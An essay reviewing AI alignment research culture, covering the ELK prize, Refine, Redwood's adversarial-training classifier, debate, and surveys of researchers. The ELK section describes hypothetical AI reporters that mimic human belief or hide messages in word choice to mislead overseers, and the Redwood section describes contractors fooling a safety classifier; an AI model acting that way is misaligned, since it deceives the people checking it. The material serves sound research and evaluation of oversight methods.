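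If Yudkowsky and Soares count their list of incidents as support for the theory of alien drives, they also have to accept, as they seem reluctant to do, that a clean record would have counted against it. Their theory can then be tested to some extent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the theory made such incidents 90% likely by 2025, while the view that AI is easy to make friendly made them only 30% likely. The incidents would then triple the odds in favour of alien drives, but if none had occurred, the odds would have fallen to a seventh. Barnett and colleagues' best point is that the pessimists didn't publish any numbers of their own in advance.

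Some people had told Soares that they would start to worry if language models turned out to be mysteriously bad at ethical questions. In his 2022 review, he protested that he had never predicted this, and that he didn't expect much more evidence before the danger arrived. The date shows that he didn't invent this as an excuse after chatbots turned out to be polite. His reply also confirms that he thinks ordinary tests will teach researchers little about the central danger, which is much of what his critics object to.

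### Effects on research and on morale

There is no sign that the critique stopped any of the main projects it attacked. Christiano's group published its ELK report in December 2021, a month after Yudkowsky had called most such work fake or pointless, and continued in the same direction after Soares's review. OpenAI announced its plan to use AI to help with alignment research in August 2022, a month after that review. Both groups had money and established reputations, so we can infer little from their persistence about how researchers without those advantages responded.

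The critique probably influenced what people studied. Yudkowsky's worry that training could produce a system with aims of its own reappeared in 2019, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues, one of them from MIRI, analysed how this might happen and named deceptive alignment. Researchers have since run experiments on it. Others shared Yudkowsky's worry, so the credit isn't all his. But this specific objection led to research, while his general verdict of 2021 led mostly to an argument about whether he had been fair.

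MIRI itself is the clearest case of pessimism ending research. In 2020 it announced that its leaders had lost hope in the main line of work it had pursued privately since 2017. Early in 2024 it moved its main effort to policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

Most of the evidence about morale comes from people's reports about themselves or their acquaintances. A reader of Soares's review wrote that Yudkowsky's April 2022 post, which urged people to aim for "death with dignity", had given them serious mental health problems for a few months, and they believed many others had reacted the same way. Bensinger apologised. Shimi had to talk three people he mentored out of believing that they needed advanced mathematics before they could contribute. He also thought that MIRI's attitude had put off machine learning researchers for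 years. There is no reason to doubt that these people were distressed or discouraged, but none of them names a project that somebody dropped, and there is no count of how many people stayed away.

The dispute is weaker evidence for the esteem claim than it looks. People read Yudkowsky's criticism because he was already prominent from founding LessWrong, co-founding MIRI and writing about AI risk for years, not from criticizing other people's proposals. Christiano was best known for making proposals, and his reply and "AGI Ruin" are both among the most upvoted LessWrong posts of 2022. The student who kept quiet that June had a criticism to make, not a proposal, and withheld it partly because readers might not take an unknown person seriously.

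## Proposals that were invited, tested or repaired

Few alignment proposals have a written record of the original idea, the objections and the outcome. Four efforts that do are a prize for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a research incubator called Refine, a text classifier that Redwood Research built in 2022, and debate. All four had funding and well-connected people behind them, and an idea that its author dropped after one discouraging comment leaves no such record. So these cases can show that something is possible, such as criticism leading somebody to repair a proposal, but not how often it happens.

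### The ELK prize

In early 2022, soon after publishing its report on ELK, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered outsiders between $5,000 and $50,000 for better ideas on how to train an honest reporter instead of a human simulator.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for an entry that dealt with every counterexample ARC had described so far, even if it didn't solve the problem and a new counterexample could defeat it. The largest prize was for a promising idea that ARC hadn't considered, or one that took a new idea to break. ARC would also pay for new counterexamples, and it invited people to submit a broad idea together with an argument that the idea could never work. It listed nine features of the hard cases in advance and promised to answer questions however dumb they seemed. Entrants had the stock objections before they submitted,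 whereas newcomers to a forum usually meet them after posting.

According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged 30 proposals from 25 people in an early round and paid $70,000 in total for eight of them. The contest had received 197 proposals when it closed in February. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000, but no prize of $50,000.

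Prize money alone doesn't guarantee such a response. An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019 and drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. Its organisers thought it lacked prestige and took too much of their time. ARC's sharply defined problem and the long report explaining it may have attracted people as much as the prizes did.

Sixteen of the prize-winning people and teams had the same basic idea, more than ARC listed under all the other headings combined. They wanted to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI, such as one that tries to guess what is going on inside the system. True answers should help the second AI more than answers based on a human's mistaken beliefs.

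ARC first replied that the reporter could hide messages in its wording, for example by using "the diamond is safe" to convey one thing and "the diamond's safe" to convey another, while both sentences mislead the person reading them. ARC thought a reporter could almost always find some way to do this, so entrants who hadn't prevented it got at most an honourable mention. Other entrants limited the reporter to a few possible answers, or checked its answers against each other for consistency. To counter these proposals, ARC had to imagine a reporter that invents a consistent but false world and encodes its message in details nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded these proposals prizes.

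The other families of proposals met similar replies.

| Strategy | Why it might favour an honest reporter | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise answers that jump when the world barely changes | A thief raises a screen in front of the camera, faster each time. Once it goes up between two frames, a person's belief flips, but the truth stays the same. | The system may store facts as sentences. Adding "not" is then a tiny change, and the honest answer jumps too. |
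| Penalise reliance on many parts of the system | Truth and appearance depend on different parts. | It sometimes takes fewer parts to work out what a person will believe than what is true. |
| Train a series of reporters on gradually more capable systems | Honesty may be simplest at the start, and small updates may preserve it. | The system may begin to model the world in a second way, which is harder to translate than to ignore. |
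| Compress the system's state before the reporter sees it | Compression might discard what the reporter needs to guess human beliefs. | The best compression may itself work by simulating a person. |

In nearly every case, then, the counterexample was a new version of the reporter that imitates human belief. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account of the contest, calls the last version a "heroically perverse compression scheme", and ARC admitted that it wasn't clear whether any computer could feasibly run it. Under ARC's rules the proposal still counts as broken. But an engineer would learn very little from the counterexample about what an ordinary neural network would do with the proposal, and would have to try it to find out.

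ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But it had already considered most of the approaches, and it had underestimated how much the entrants' ideas would overlap. Wentworth made the same complaint about newcomers' ideas later that year. ARC also acknowledged that its standards had differed somewhat between the two halves of the contest and that it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes. It added that failing to win a prize was only weak evidence of an idea's value.

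None of the proposals solved ELK. In April Mark Xu, one of the report's three authors, wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a "simple trick". Astral Codex Ten reports that he still put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. The entrants learned the problem, which was one of the contest's main purposes. Holden Karnofsky, whose proposals would have earned $15,000 if he hadn't sat on ARC's board, spent an estimated 20 to 30 hours on the exercise. He didn't think he had found anything exciting, but he came to understand the report well enough to nitpick it.

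The contest is evidence against the idea that people won't propose anything once they know experts will look for flaws. Entrants knew exactly which flaws the experts would look for. They also knew that somebody would read their work and might pay for it, which few authors on the forums can expect. Because ARC asked only for written arguments, the contest doesn't show whether people would have gone on to build prototypes.

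### Paying for criticism

Later in 2022 the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a contest for criticism of effective altruism, including "red teaming", in which someone looks for flaws in a plan or a piece of research. The organisers received 341 entries over three months and divided $120,000 among 31 of them.

| | ELK prize | Criticism contest |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 197 | 341 |
| Awards | 56 | 31 |
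| Total paid | $274,000 | $120,000 |
| Share of entries that won something | 28% | 9% |
| Money paid per entry | about $1,390 | about $350 |

The criticism contest attracted more entries than the ELK contest for less than half the money, but the two differed too much to show that people in the movement would rather criticise than build. Anyone with an opinion about charity could enter the criticism contest, and could submit an essay they were going to write anyway, whereas an ELK entrant first had to absorb a long technical report. Funders paid about four times as much per entry for proposals, but this is weak evidence that they rewarded building more, because ARC was also looking for people it might want to hire.

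The best entries in the criticism contest took a great deal of work. Alex Bates examined the model that the charity evaluator GiveWell uses to estimate what its recommended charities achieve for each dollar. Jennifer Lin reviewed an influential forecast of when transformative AI might arrive, which estimated the computing power needed from comparisons with animal brains and evolution. Prizes may be one way to get the careful reviews that alignment researchers say they lack, though neither of these winning entries reviewed an alignment proposal.

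The blogger Scott Alexander was sceptical of the enthusiasm for self-criticism at the time. He argued that people often welcome attacks on their whole field, which commit nobody to changing anything, but resist specific ones. If so, a movement can hold a criticism contest and still be bad at taking criticism. It may also hold general critics in high esteem but give little credit to someone who finds a specific mistake in a particular plan.

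### Refine

Adam Shimi tried to get more new proposals by training people to make them. In 2022, the year he defended flawed ideas in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, he started Refine, a research incubator in London. He thought existing mentors steered newcomers towards a few established directions, so Refine paid five people to develop their own from August to October, with some teaching and a lot of feedback. Conjecture hosted the programme, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within effective altruism, paid for it.

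In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the result "0/5" against his original target. He had wanted researchers with radically different agendas, comparable to people such as Christiano and Wentworth, who had each founded a line of work. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected way of helping the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly.

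He blamed the programme's design. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so the applicants resembled each other, and he had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He had looked for people who wanted to start working on theoretical alignment immediately, could tolerate the uncertainty of independent research, had their own ideas and could change their minds. Each of the five still needed to improve in at least one of these areas.

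He also thought he should have taught the problem itself more thoroughly at the start. The exercises he now favoured included "poking as many holes as possible in models of alignment". He was one of the field's warmest defenders of productive mistakes, and he hadn't changed his mind about proposals. But he now wanted participants to find flaws in ways of understanding the problem before they committed to a solution. This suggests that practice in criticism can be part of learning to build.

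Shimi didn't say that critics had crushed anyone's idea. The participants posted about 25 pieces on the Alignment Forum, and the few whose reception is easy to see drew little reaction. LessWrong's tag page *Refine* lists two from 20 August. One, which proposes a benchmark for alignment proposals, has 25 points and two comments. The other, which treats AI safety as an engineering problem, has 36 points and four comments. Shimi's account of what went wrong has 108 points. Readers may have preferred the story of a failure, or they may have known Shimi better than the participants.

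Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. Others were less positive, but he gave more weight to the praise because of what he called "the base negativity of the field". His view of the field is one insider's impression, but it is consistent with the complaint that AI safety culture rewards flaw-finding over building.

None of the five participants founded a radically new agenda, but this is weak evidence against the approach. If each had a one-in-five chance of doing so, all five would still fail about a third of the time. Shimi also assessed the results only a few weeks after the programme ended, whereas Wentworth thought most newcomers need five years. All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine.

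He didn't run Refine again. He had come to suspect that by training people to find new directions, he was leaving the hard question of what alignment requires to the next generation, even though he had his own plan for working on it. MATS and other programmes were also expanding, and he had shared some of his ideas about productive mistakes with the people who ran MATS. He didn't expect MATS to replace an effort to recruit people from very different backgrounds, but Refine hadn't managed to recruit them either.

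### Redwood's injury classifier

While ARC and Refine asked people for ideas, Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit in Berkeley, built a system and then tried to break it. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested whether adversarial training could make a system extremely reliable. In adversarial training, people or programs look for inputs that a model gets wrong, retrain it with those inputs added to its training data, and repeat.

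They deliberately chose a simple task. A language model read three sentences of a story and suggested a fourth, and a classifier had to reject any suggestion in which somebody got hurt. An injury represented a catastrophe that must never happen. The team hired contractors to write passages that would fool the classifier, and gave them a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

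The filter could be set strictly enough to reject more than half of all suggestions with hardly any loss of quality. Raters preferred the unfiltered text about 51% of the time, when 50% would have meant no difference. Before any adversarial training, the strict filter cut the share of suggestions with an injury from about 2.5% to 0.003%. After the training, the estimate was 0.002%, but the uncertainty was too large to show a real improvement. Contractors with the tool did take longer to fool the retrained classifier, needing 26 minutes per success instead of 13.

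The team's first announcement was upbeat. One reader had hoped the project would make an attack many orders of magnitude harder, not twice as hard, and asked whether it had worked at all. A team member replied that he had "100%" been hoping for more too.

Another reader questioned the team's cost comparison. The team had calculated that finding one failure by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 examples and cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. The reader pointed out that people without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. The team agreed and ran that comparison, which showed that the tool made contractors only about twice as fast.

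That September the team published a more sober account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, who posts as dmz, regretted having given a misleading impression of how much they had accomplished. Adversarial training hadn't reduced the rate of random failures or removed the worst ones. A colleague needed about 40 minutes to fool the classifier with a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies on the spot. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

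dmz didn't count the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because the team could see several mistakes of its own.

- The contractors' instructions were to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as an indirect hint that someone had been killed the day before. The classifier hardly ever trained on blatant ones.
- The team retrained the model only once while collecting examples with its final tool. Contractors could repeat a few tricks, and the classifier may have learned to recognise the tricks rather than the injuries.
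- A small model can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence. A larger model might do better, but that would teach researchers little about systems that understand perfectly well and do harm anyway.

The team therefore planned to move to simpler tasks that a computer could check, where it could learn faster than with human contractors.

Critics improved the project's claims and the design of later experiments, but nobody tried to repair the classifier. The critics could be specific because they had a working system with failure rates to argue about. Before the project began, it would have been fair to guess that the classifier wouldn't be robust, but nobody would have learned from that guess that the contractors' instructions were wrong.

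Redwood's report of its failure has 143 points on LessWrong, and one reader praised the team for not insisting on a positive story. Builders can evidently earn respect by reporting a failure, but Redwood was well known and well funded, and an unknown author with a broken prototype might have been received differently.

Outside critics later argued that Redwood had chosen an unusually hard version of the problem, in which attackers may write anything, and that more reading or talking to specialists might have led it to choose differently. They conceded that more desk research could also lead researchers to dismiss ideas too easily and learn less from experiments. Both risks are real, but Redwood's mistake was probably the less serious one. It spent months on a prototype and learned from it how to run the next project, which it would not have learned by rejecting the idea at the outset.

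### How debate acquired a flaw and a repair

Debate has the longest record of the four proposals and is the clearest case of an objection leading to a better design. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in 2018. In their theoretical argument, they compared debate to a board game. A judge working alone would have to examine an enormous tree of possible moves to tell whether a position is winning, but if two perfect players play it out, the judge has to follow only one line of play.

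In complexity theory, a judge who can check a single short proof can settle the problems in a class called NP, while the same judge listening to two ideal debaters can settle those in PSPACE, a class researchers believe is far larger. The three also built a small prototype in which two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw only six pixels. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% when it saw six pixels without a debate.

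Beth Barnes, Christiano and others at OpenAI then had people debate physics problems in front of judges who couldn't solve them. Whenever the dishonest side found a winning trick, the researchers changed the rules. For instance, a debater could use a vague word in one sense and later claim to have meant another. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater from the earlier point, who didn't know how the argument had continued and so couldn't adjust the definition to suit it.

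In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a debating trick they couldn't prevent, which they called an obfuscated argument. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims of each that it contains no factor. Her opponent may know that one of these claims is false, because quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. But neither debater can tell which claim is false, because that would mean factoring the number. The opponent can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the judge can't accept that as a refutation, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, sound argument.

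The 2018 theorem still held, since it assumed ideal debaters with unlimited computing power. But it was no longer promising for real systems, because a false case had turned out to be easy to make and practically impossible to expose.

Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras published a partial answer in 2023. In June 2025 they published a more direct one, prover-estimator debate, a new game in which the two AI systems have different jobs.

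1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that together support it.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, so the prover's ignorance of it no longer protects her. The estimator can give the claim about each of the thousand ranges a 99.9% chance of being true. If the chances were independent, all thousand claims would hold only about 37% of the time, so the prover hasn't established that the number is prime. To win, she has to point to an estimate that is clearly wrong in a direction that helps her. The estimates for the 999 true claims are each off by a tenth of a percentage point, which gains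 her almost nothing. The estimate for the one false claim is badly wrong, but she doesn't know which claim it is, and exposing it would defeat her own case.

The repair works only for stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions don't change when the estimates change slightly. An average of a thousand measurements is stable, because if each measurement is off by a tenth of a point, the average is off by no more than that. A chain of a thousand steps that must all hold is not stable, and some correct arguments have that form. For stable arguments, Brown-Cohen and his colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. It is not yet known whether the questions people will most want to ask a powerful AI have stable arguments.

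Builders did most of the criticism in this case. Christiano and Irving had co-written the proposal, and Christiano later helped to find its flaw, while Irving helped to repair it. They were well placed to find the flaw and had strong reason to fix it, so the case shows little about how proposals fare when a stranger criticizes them in the comments. The repair took four and a half years, even with some of the original team still working on it.

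Other researchers built and tested debate despite a known and fundamental objection to it. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading short arguments for two rival answers did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported much better results with language models as debaters. Among judges who hadn't read the story they were asked about, debate raised the accuracy of models from 48% to 76% and of people from 60% to 88%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks that year. It beat an arrangement in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't, but results on other tasks were mixed.

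But these experiments barely test the objection. When the answer lies in a short story and the judge can check quotations, a dishonest debater has little chance to make an argument whose flaw nobody can find. The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate is theoretical and includes no experiments with trained models. To test the repair, researchers would have to give debaters problems on which obfuscation helps the dishonest side and see whether the new rules remove that advantage. They wouldn't need superhuman models, since anyone can make a number that is hard to factor by multiplying two large primes.

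## Surveys, interviews and hiring

Several people have asked AI safety researchers what is wrong with their field. None of the published summaries lists harsh criticism of proposals among its main themes. Employers have told interviewers that they mostly want people who run experiments. Both findings count against the complaint, though the surveys rarely asked about it directly or reached people who had left the field.

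### Seventeen interviews about mistakes

Euan McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published in May 2024. He asked them how human-level AI might arrive, how it might cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. His last question was whether the AI safety community had made, or was making, any big mistakes. He looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, favouring those who were senior and easy to reach.

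*What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* summarises the answers to the last question. Nine people thought the movement relied too heavily on certain theoretical arguments for AI risk, namely Yudkowsky's and those in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Four complained that the research itself was too theoretical, though they mostly meant past research. Eight found the movement too insular. Two of the eight wanted more contact with academia, because work that appears only on the forums gets less peer review and much of it lacks the feedback loops of ordinary science. Four thought people were too ready to adopt the views of a few leaders, which Alex Turner described as "hero worship".

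McLean warns that these numbers are minimums. The conversations were loosely structured, so the eight people who didn't mention theoretical arguments may have agreed with the nine who did.

The nine objected to the case for worrying about AI, not to how people treat proposals for aligning it. The two who regretted the lack of peer review wanted more criticism. Evan Hubinger came closest to the complaint, but he was talking about policy. He thought Conjecture was wrong to oppose sensible measures, such as AI companies' responsible scaling policies, for not going far enough. But an open question about mistakes is a weak test. Even if McLean had picked his 17 people at random and none of them had mentioned harsh critics, about one in six researchers overall might still have mentioned them if asked.

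Hubinger also defended MIRI's theoretical work, saying that nobody had capable general-purpose models to experiment on when MIRI did most of it. If he is right, the early shortage of prototypes had a cause unrelated to critics. One commenter replied that some experiments could have started sooner. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, later found ways to beat strong Go programs, and the commenter thought someone could have done this shortly after the open-source program Leela Zero came out in 2017. Another commenter doubted that experiments would have helped much, arguing that the algorithms that matter most don't exist yet.

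The commenter who brought up Go largely agreed about academia, saying that journals had rejected some good ideas but that writing for publication often improves the science, for instance by making authors supply both theory and results. They thought years of being ignored by the scientific establishment had left AI safety with something like a trauma response. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people who expect AGI within two years may simply feel they have no time to write papers.

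McLean's sample leaves out the people most likely to disagree with the nine. Many of his interviewees criticised MIRI, but none of the MIRI staff he approached was available. Everyone he asked already took the risk of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. One commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk* thought the 17 were also culturally close to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field. Another disliked the exercise, comparing it to asking Alice what Bob does that's stupid and then asking Bob about Alice.

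### What researchers expect their colleagues to think

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, who work at AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024). They recruited nearly all of them through a LessWrong post that promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most respondents were under 30, and 18% helped to lead an alignment organisation. A survey advertised on LessWrong will miss researchers who avoid the site, including any who avoid it because of the criticism there.

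Respondents gave their own views on various claims, then guessed the views of the alignment community as a whole. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and least enthusiastic about theory. They also predicted this ranking accurately. Even among people recruited through a forum known for theory, experimental work was more popular than theory by 2024.

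Respondents were much worse at predicting some of their colleagues' other opinions. Most disagreed that people should not do alignment research if it has some chance of advancing AI capabilities, but they expected the community to agree. Newcomers often meet this objection. An author might drop an idea for fear of an objection that most researchers don't hold, and a few commenters who raise it often could make it look like the general view.

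Respondents also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much their colleagues valued high intelligence as the quality that makes someone effective, and underestimated how much their colleagues valued hard work and the ability to collaborate. In the psychology experiments, students who were trying to look clever wrote harsher reviews. If alignment researchers wrongly believe that their colleagues prize cleverness above everything else, some may criticise harshly to win respect that few colleagues would give them for it. No one seems to have tested this in the field, but it would explain how a culture could feel harsher than its members want.

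In the survey's written comments, some respondents worried that a few thought leaders had too much influence, that the field had no good way of correcting itself, and that it might reward good communication over real progress. The last worry could apply to anyone who communicates well, whether they criticise proposals or write them. Berg and colleagues had a language model summarise the comments and then picked out what they called an "opinionated" set of takeaways, so it isn't clear how many people held each view.

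Berg and colleagues suspect that interpretability and evaluations are popular because researchers can make quick, measurable and "prestigious" progress there. This resembles John Wentworth's charge that the field gives too much credit for easy building. But it is a guess, and AE Studio has an interest in it, since it says it wants to pursue neglected approaches.

### People who leave

Spencer Greenberg, a researcher on psychology and decision-making, surveyed about 80 people who work on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. According to *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, 45% had thought about quitting or doing less of this work. About two-thirds found it hard to stop thinking about their work, around six in ten reported imposter syndrome, and nearly as many reported burnout. Interpersonal difficulties were less common. Imposter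 syndrome might be related to a critical culture, but the survey can't show that.

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a 2026 essay by someone who spent the summer among AI safety organisations in Berkeley, points out that Greenberg's respondents selected themselves. The essay describes people who burned out because their colleagues, housemates and friends all talked about AI. Some junior people were also surprised that senior colleagues gave unclear instructions or failed to follow through. The essay doesn't mention anyone who left because critics had attacked their ideas.

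Other ambitious young researchers report similar strain. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bene compared Greenberg's figures with surveys of academics he had found with a chatbot's help. In one survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because work was affecting their mental health. The questions were different, so the gap between 45% and 51% means little, but the figures are not evidence that AI safety is unusually bad at keeping people.

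Bene thought a shortage of stable jobs explained much of the strain. He cited a MATS follow-up of a cohort of 18 people five months after their extended fellowships. A third were doing independent research, about 17% had jobs at established organisations and another 17% were unemployed. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, an analysis of 647 former fellows from nine programmes, found that about one in five had done more than one fellowship. People who need a new grant or fellowship every few months have good reasons to leave even if readers respond kindly to their work.

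These surveys mostly reach people who stayed in AI safety, so they could miss a real problem. Bene cites a MATS figure that about 80% of its alumni remain in the field. Suppose that of 100 people, 80 stay and 20 leave, and that harsh criticism seriously discouraged 5% of the stayers and half of the leavers. A survey of the stayers would find that 5% were seriously discouraged, but the share of the whole group is 14%. To measure the real share, someone would have to contact everyone on a complete list of former fellows or grant recipients, including those who left, and ask what they had been working on and why they stopped.

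### Whom employers want

MATS interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024 about the kinds of researcher that technical safety teams needed. The interviews were anonymous and lasted half an hour to two hours. In their write-up, yams, Jones and colleagues sorted researchers into three types.

- Connectors think up new research directions and link theory to experiment. The examples include Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner.
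- Iterators run many experiments quickly and learn from each one. The central example is Ethan Perez, and others include Neel Nanda and Chris Olah.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are at their best when managing people and projects.

| Employer or funder | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
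| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

The companies had a long backlog of experiments to run. Small organisations had usually grown around one Connector's idea and didn't want another Connector. One interviewee said there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. In the comments, yams recalled that many interviewees wanted dozens more Iterators, about ten Amplifiers to manage them and only one or two Connectors.

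Yet many applicants to MATS and similar programmes wanted to be Connectors. According to the report, people also seem to regard it as "high-status" to have a complete model of how AGI could lead to disaster, although such models are very hard to get right. So researchers could be admired for work that few employers were hiring for.

Readers questioned how much the interviews could show. One compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need with asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Connectors start new organisations, and interviews with existing ones don't measure that need. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that the team's most important vacancy was for managers and that the report undervalued research engineers. The reply was that each manager makes room for five to ten Iterators, so the field still needs more Iterators in total.

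It is also unclear how many of the 31 were employers. Ryan Kidd, who oversaw the study, later told the podcast Into AI Safety that they were leaders or hiring managers at the major AI safety labs, but the report also lists social scientists, strategists and funders. MATS published what it considered a consensus but gave no counts, so readers can't tell how many people disagreed.

MATS did 23 more interviews in the last quarter of 2025, with hiring managers, research leads and funders at organisations it chose from its own knowledge of the field. Employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experimental work. Employers increasingly wanted "research taste", the ability to tell which directions are promising. Good taste includes rejecting weak ideas as well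 as choosing strong ones, so employers may soon pay more for good judgement about proposals, even if they don't pay for published criticism.

These employers trusted a recommendation from a researcher they knew, or their own experience of working with someone, more than interviews or even publications. Forum votes are therefore a poor guide to who gets hired. Flaw-finding could still affect hiring in a way outsiders cannot measure, since a senior researcher's private opinion of a candidate may depend partly on how well the candidate finds flaws.

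### Forum standing and paid reward

AI safety culture could reward flaw-finding over building with votes, attention and deference on forums, but not with jobs, grants and computing power. The MATS studies suggest that hiring does not favour flaw-finding over building, because employers mainly wanted people to run experiments or manage those who did, and nobody reported a shortage of people to criticise proposals.

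However, the three types don't separate critics from builders. Christiano is a Connector because he invents alignment proposals, so low demand for Connectors affects people who write original proposals as well as critics. An Iterator might build a new training method or try to make a model misbehave. Companies pay for the second kind of work, which is flaw-finding, but it involves testing existing systems rather than refuting someone's written idea.

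Employers also don't necessarily admire the people they most need. A hospital may want ten nurses for every surgeon and still give the surgeon more prestige. Comparing salaries, promotions and influence over research plans would measure esteem better than counting vacancies.

Grants are another way of rewarding work with money, but there is little evidence about what they favour. Funders told MATS in 2024 that they would rather see more proposals within a few established research directions than many speculative new ones. This is a problem for newcomers with an unusual method, even if nobody has criticised the method. *Survey of AI safety leaders*, which polled people attending a summit on existential risk in February 2026, asked which of 14 areas most needed significantly more resources. Respondents could choose up to three. Only 15% of the 58 who answered chose technical safety research,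 which ranked far below advocacy and policy. Respondents may have thought that technical research already had more of what it needed. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them influential memos to read beforehand, and guessed that those invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject.

A researcher could test the esteem claim more directly using the grant lists that some funders publish. They would sort alignment research grants by whether they pay for building or testing a method, finding failures in existing models, or criticising other people's proposals, and compare the amounts. A small total for criticism could mean that funders don't value it or that hardly anyone applies for money to do it, so the researcher would also need the rejected applications, which funders would have to share in confidence.

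## The growth of experimental alignment work since 2021

Every available count shows that experimental alignment work has grown fast since 2021. It should have grown slowly if criticism stopped most proposals before anyone built them. But the counts use widely different definitions of AI safety, and none includes proposals that their authors abandoned.

### People and papers

For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected Alignment Forum posts and preprints and used an algorithm to group them by similarity. According to a comment under *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, the study found that output rose from fewer than 20 items a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, with forum posts growing much faster than preprints. It also found that six people had each written more than 60 items.

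That fits the complaint's picture of a small field that mostly wrote posts, but the baseline doesn't show how much of the early work was experimental. A post can report an experiment, and the algorithm sorted work by subject rather than by method. Its five groups were agents, foundations, tools such as language models, governance, and human values. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarizes these groups and puts adversarial training under both agents and tools.

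In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. He found organisations with the help of an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated their staff. Of the 70 entries on his list, 54 date from 2021 or later. The list is rough, since it includes Apart Research twice and gives 10 staff to a Berkeley centre where a member counted about 18. A commenter pointed out that McAleese counted people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics who do the same work under another name.

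Estimates that include ordinary product work are much higher. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the latest of three yearly surveys of the field's research agendas, puts more than 500 people on "iterative alignment", or adjusting models by training on their output. In the 2023 edition, Gavin Leech guessed about 1,000 for much the same activity, so neither figure can be very exact. Arb Research also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) thought everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

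The number of AI safety papers has grown faster than the field's staff. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
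| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (before NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

The model's safety labels are debatable for borderline papers, and these figures omit blog posts, company reports and rejected papers. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) used a much broader definition, training a classifier to catch anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research, and the country shares in ETO's *AI safety* imply about 56,000 for 2019 to 2024. Most of that literature has little to do with the forums.

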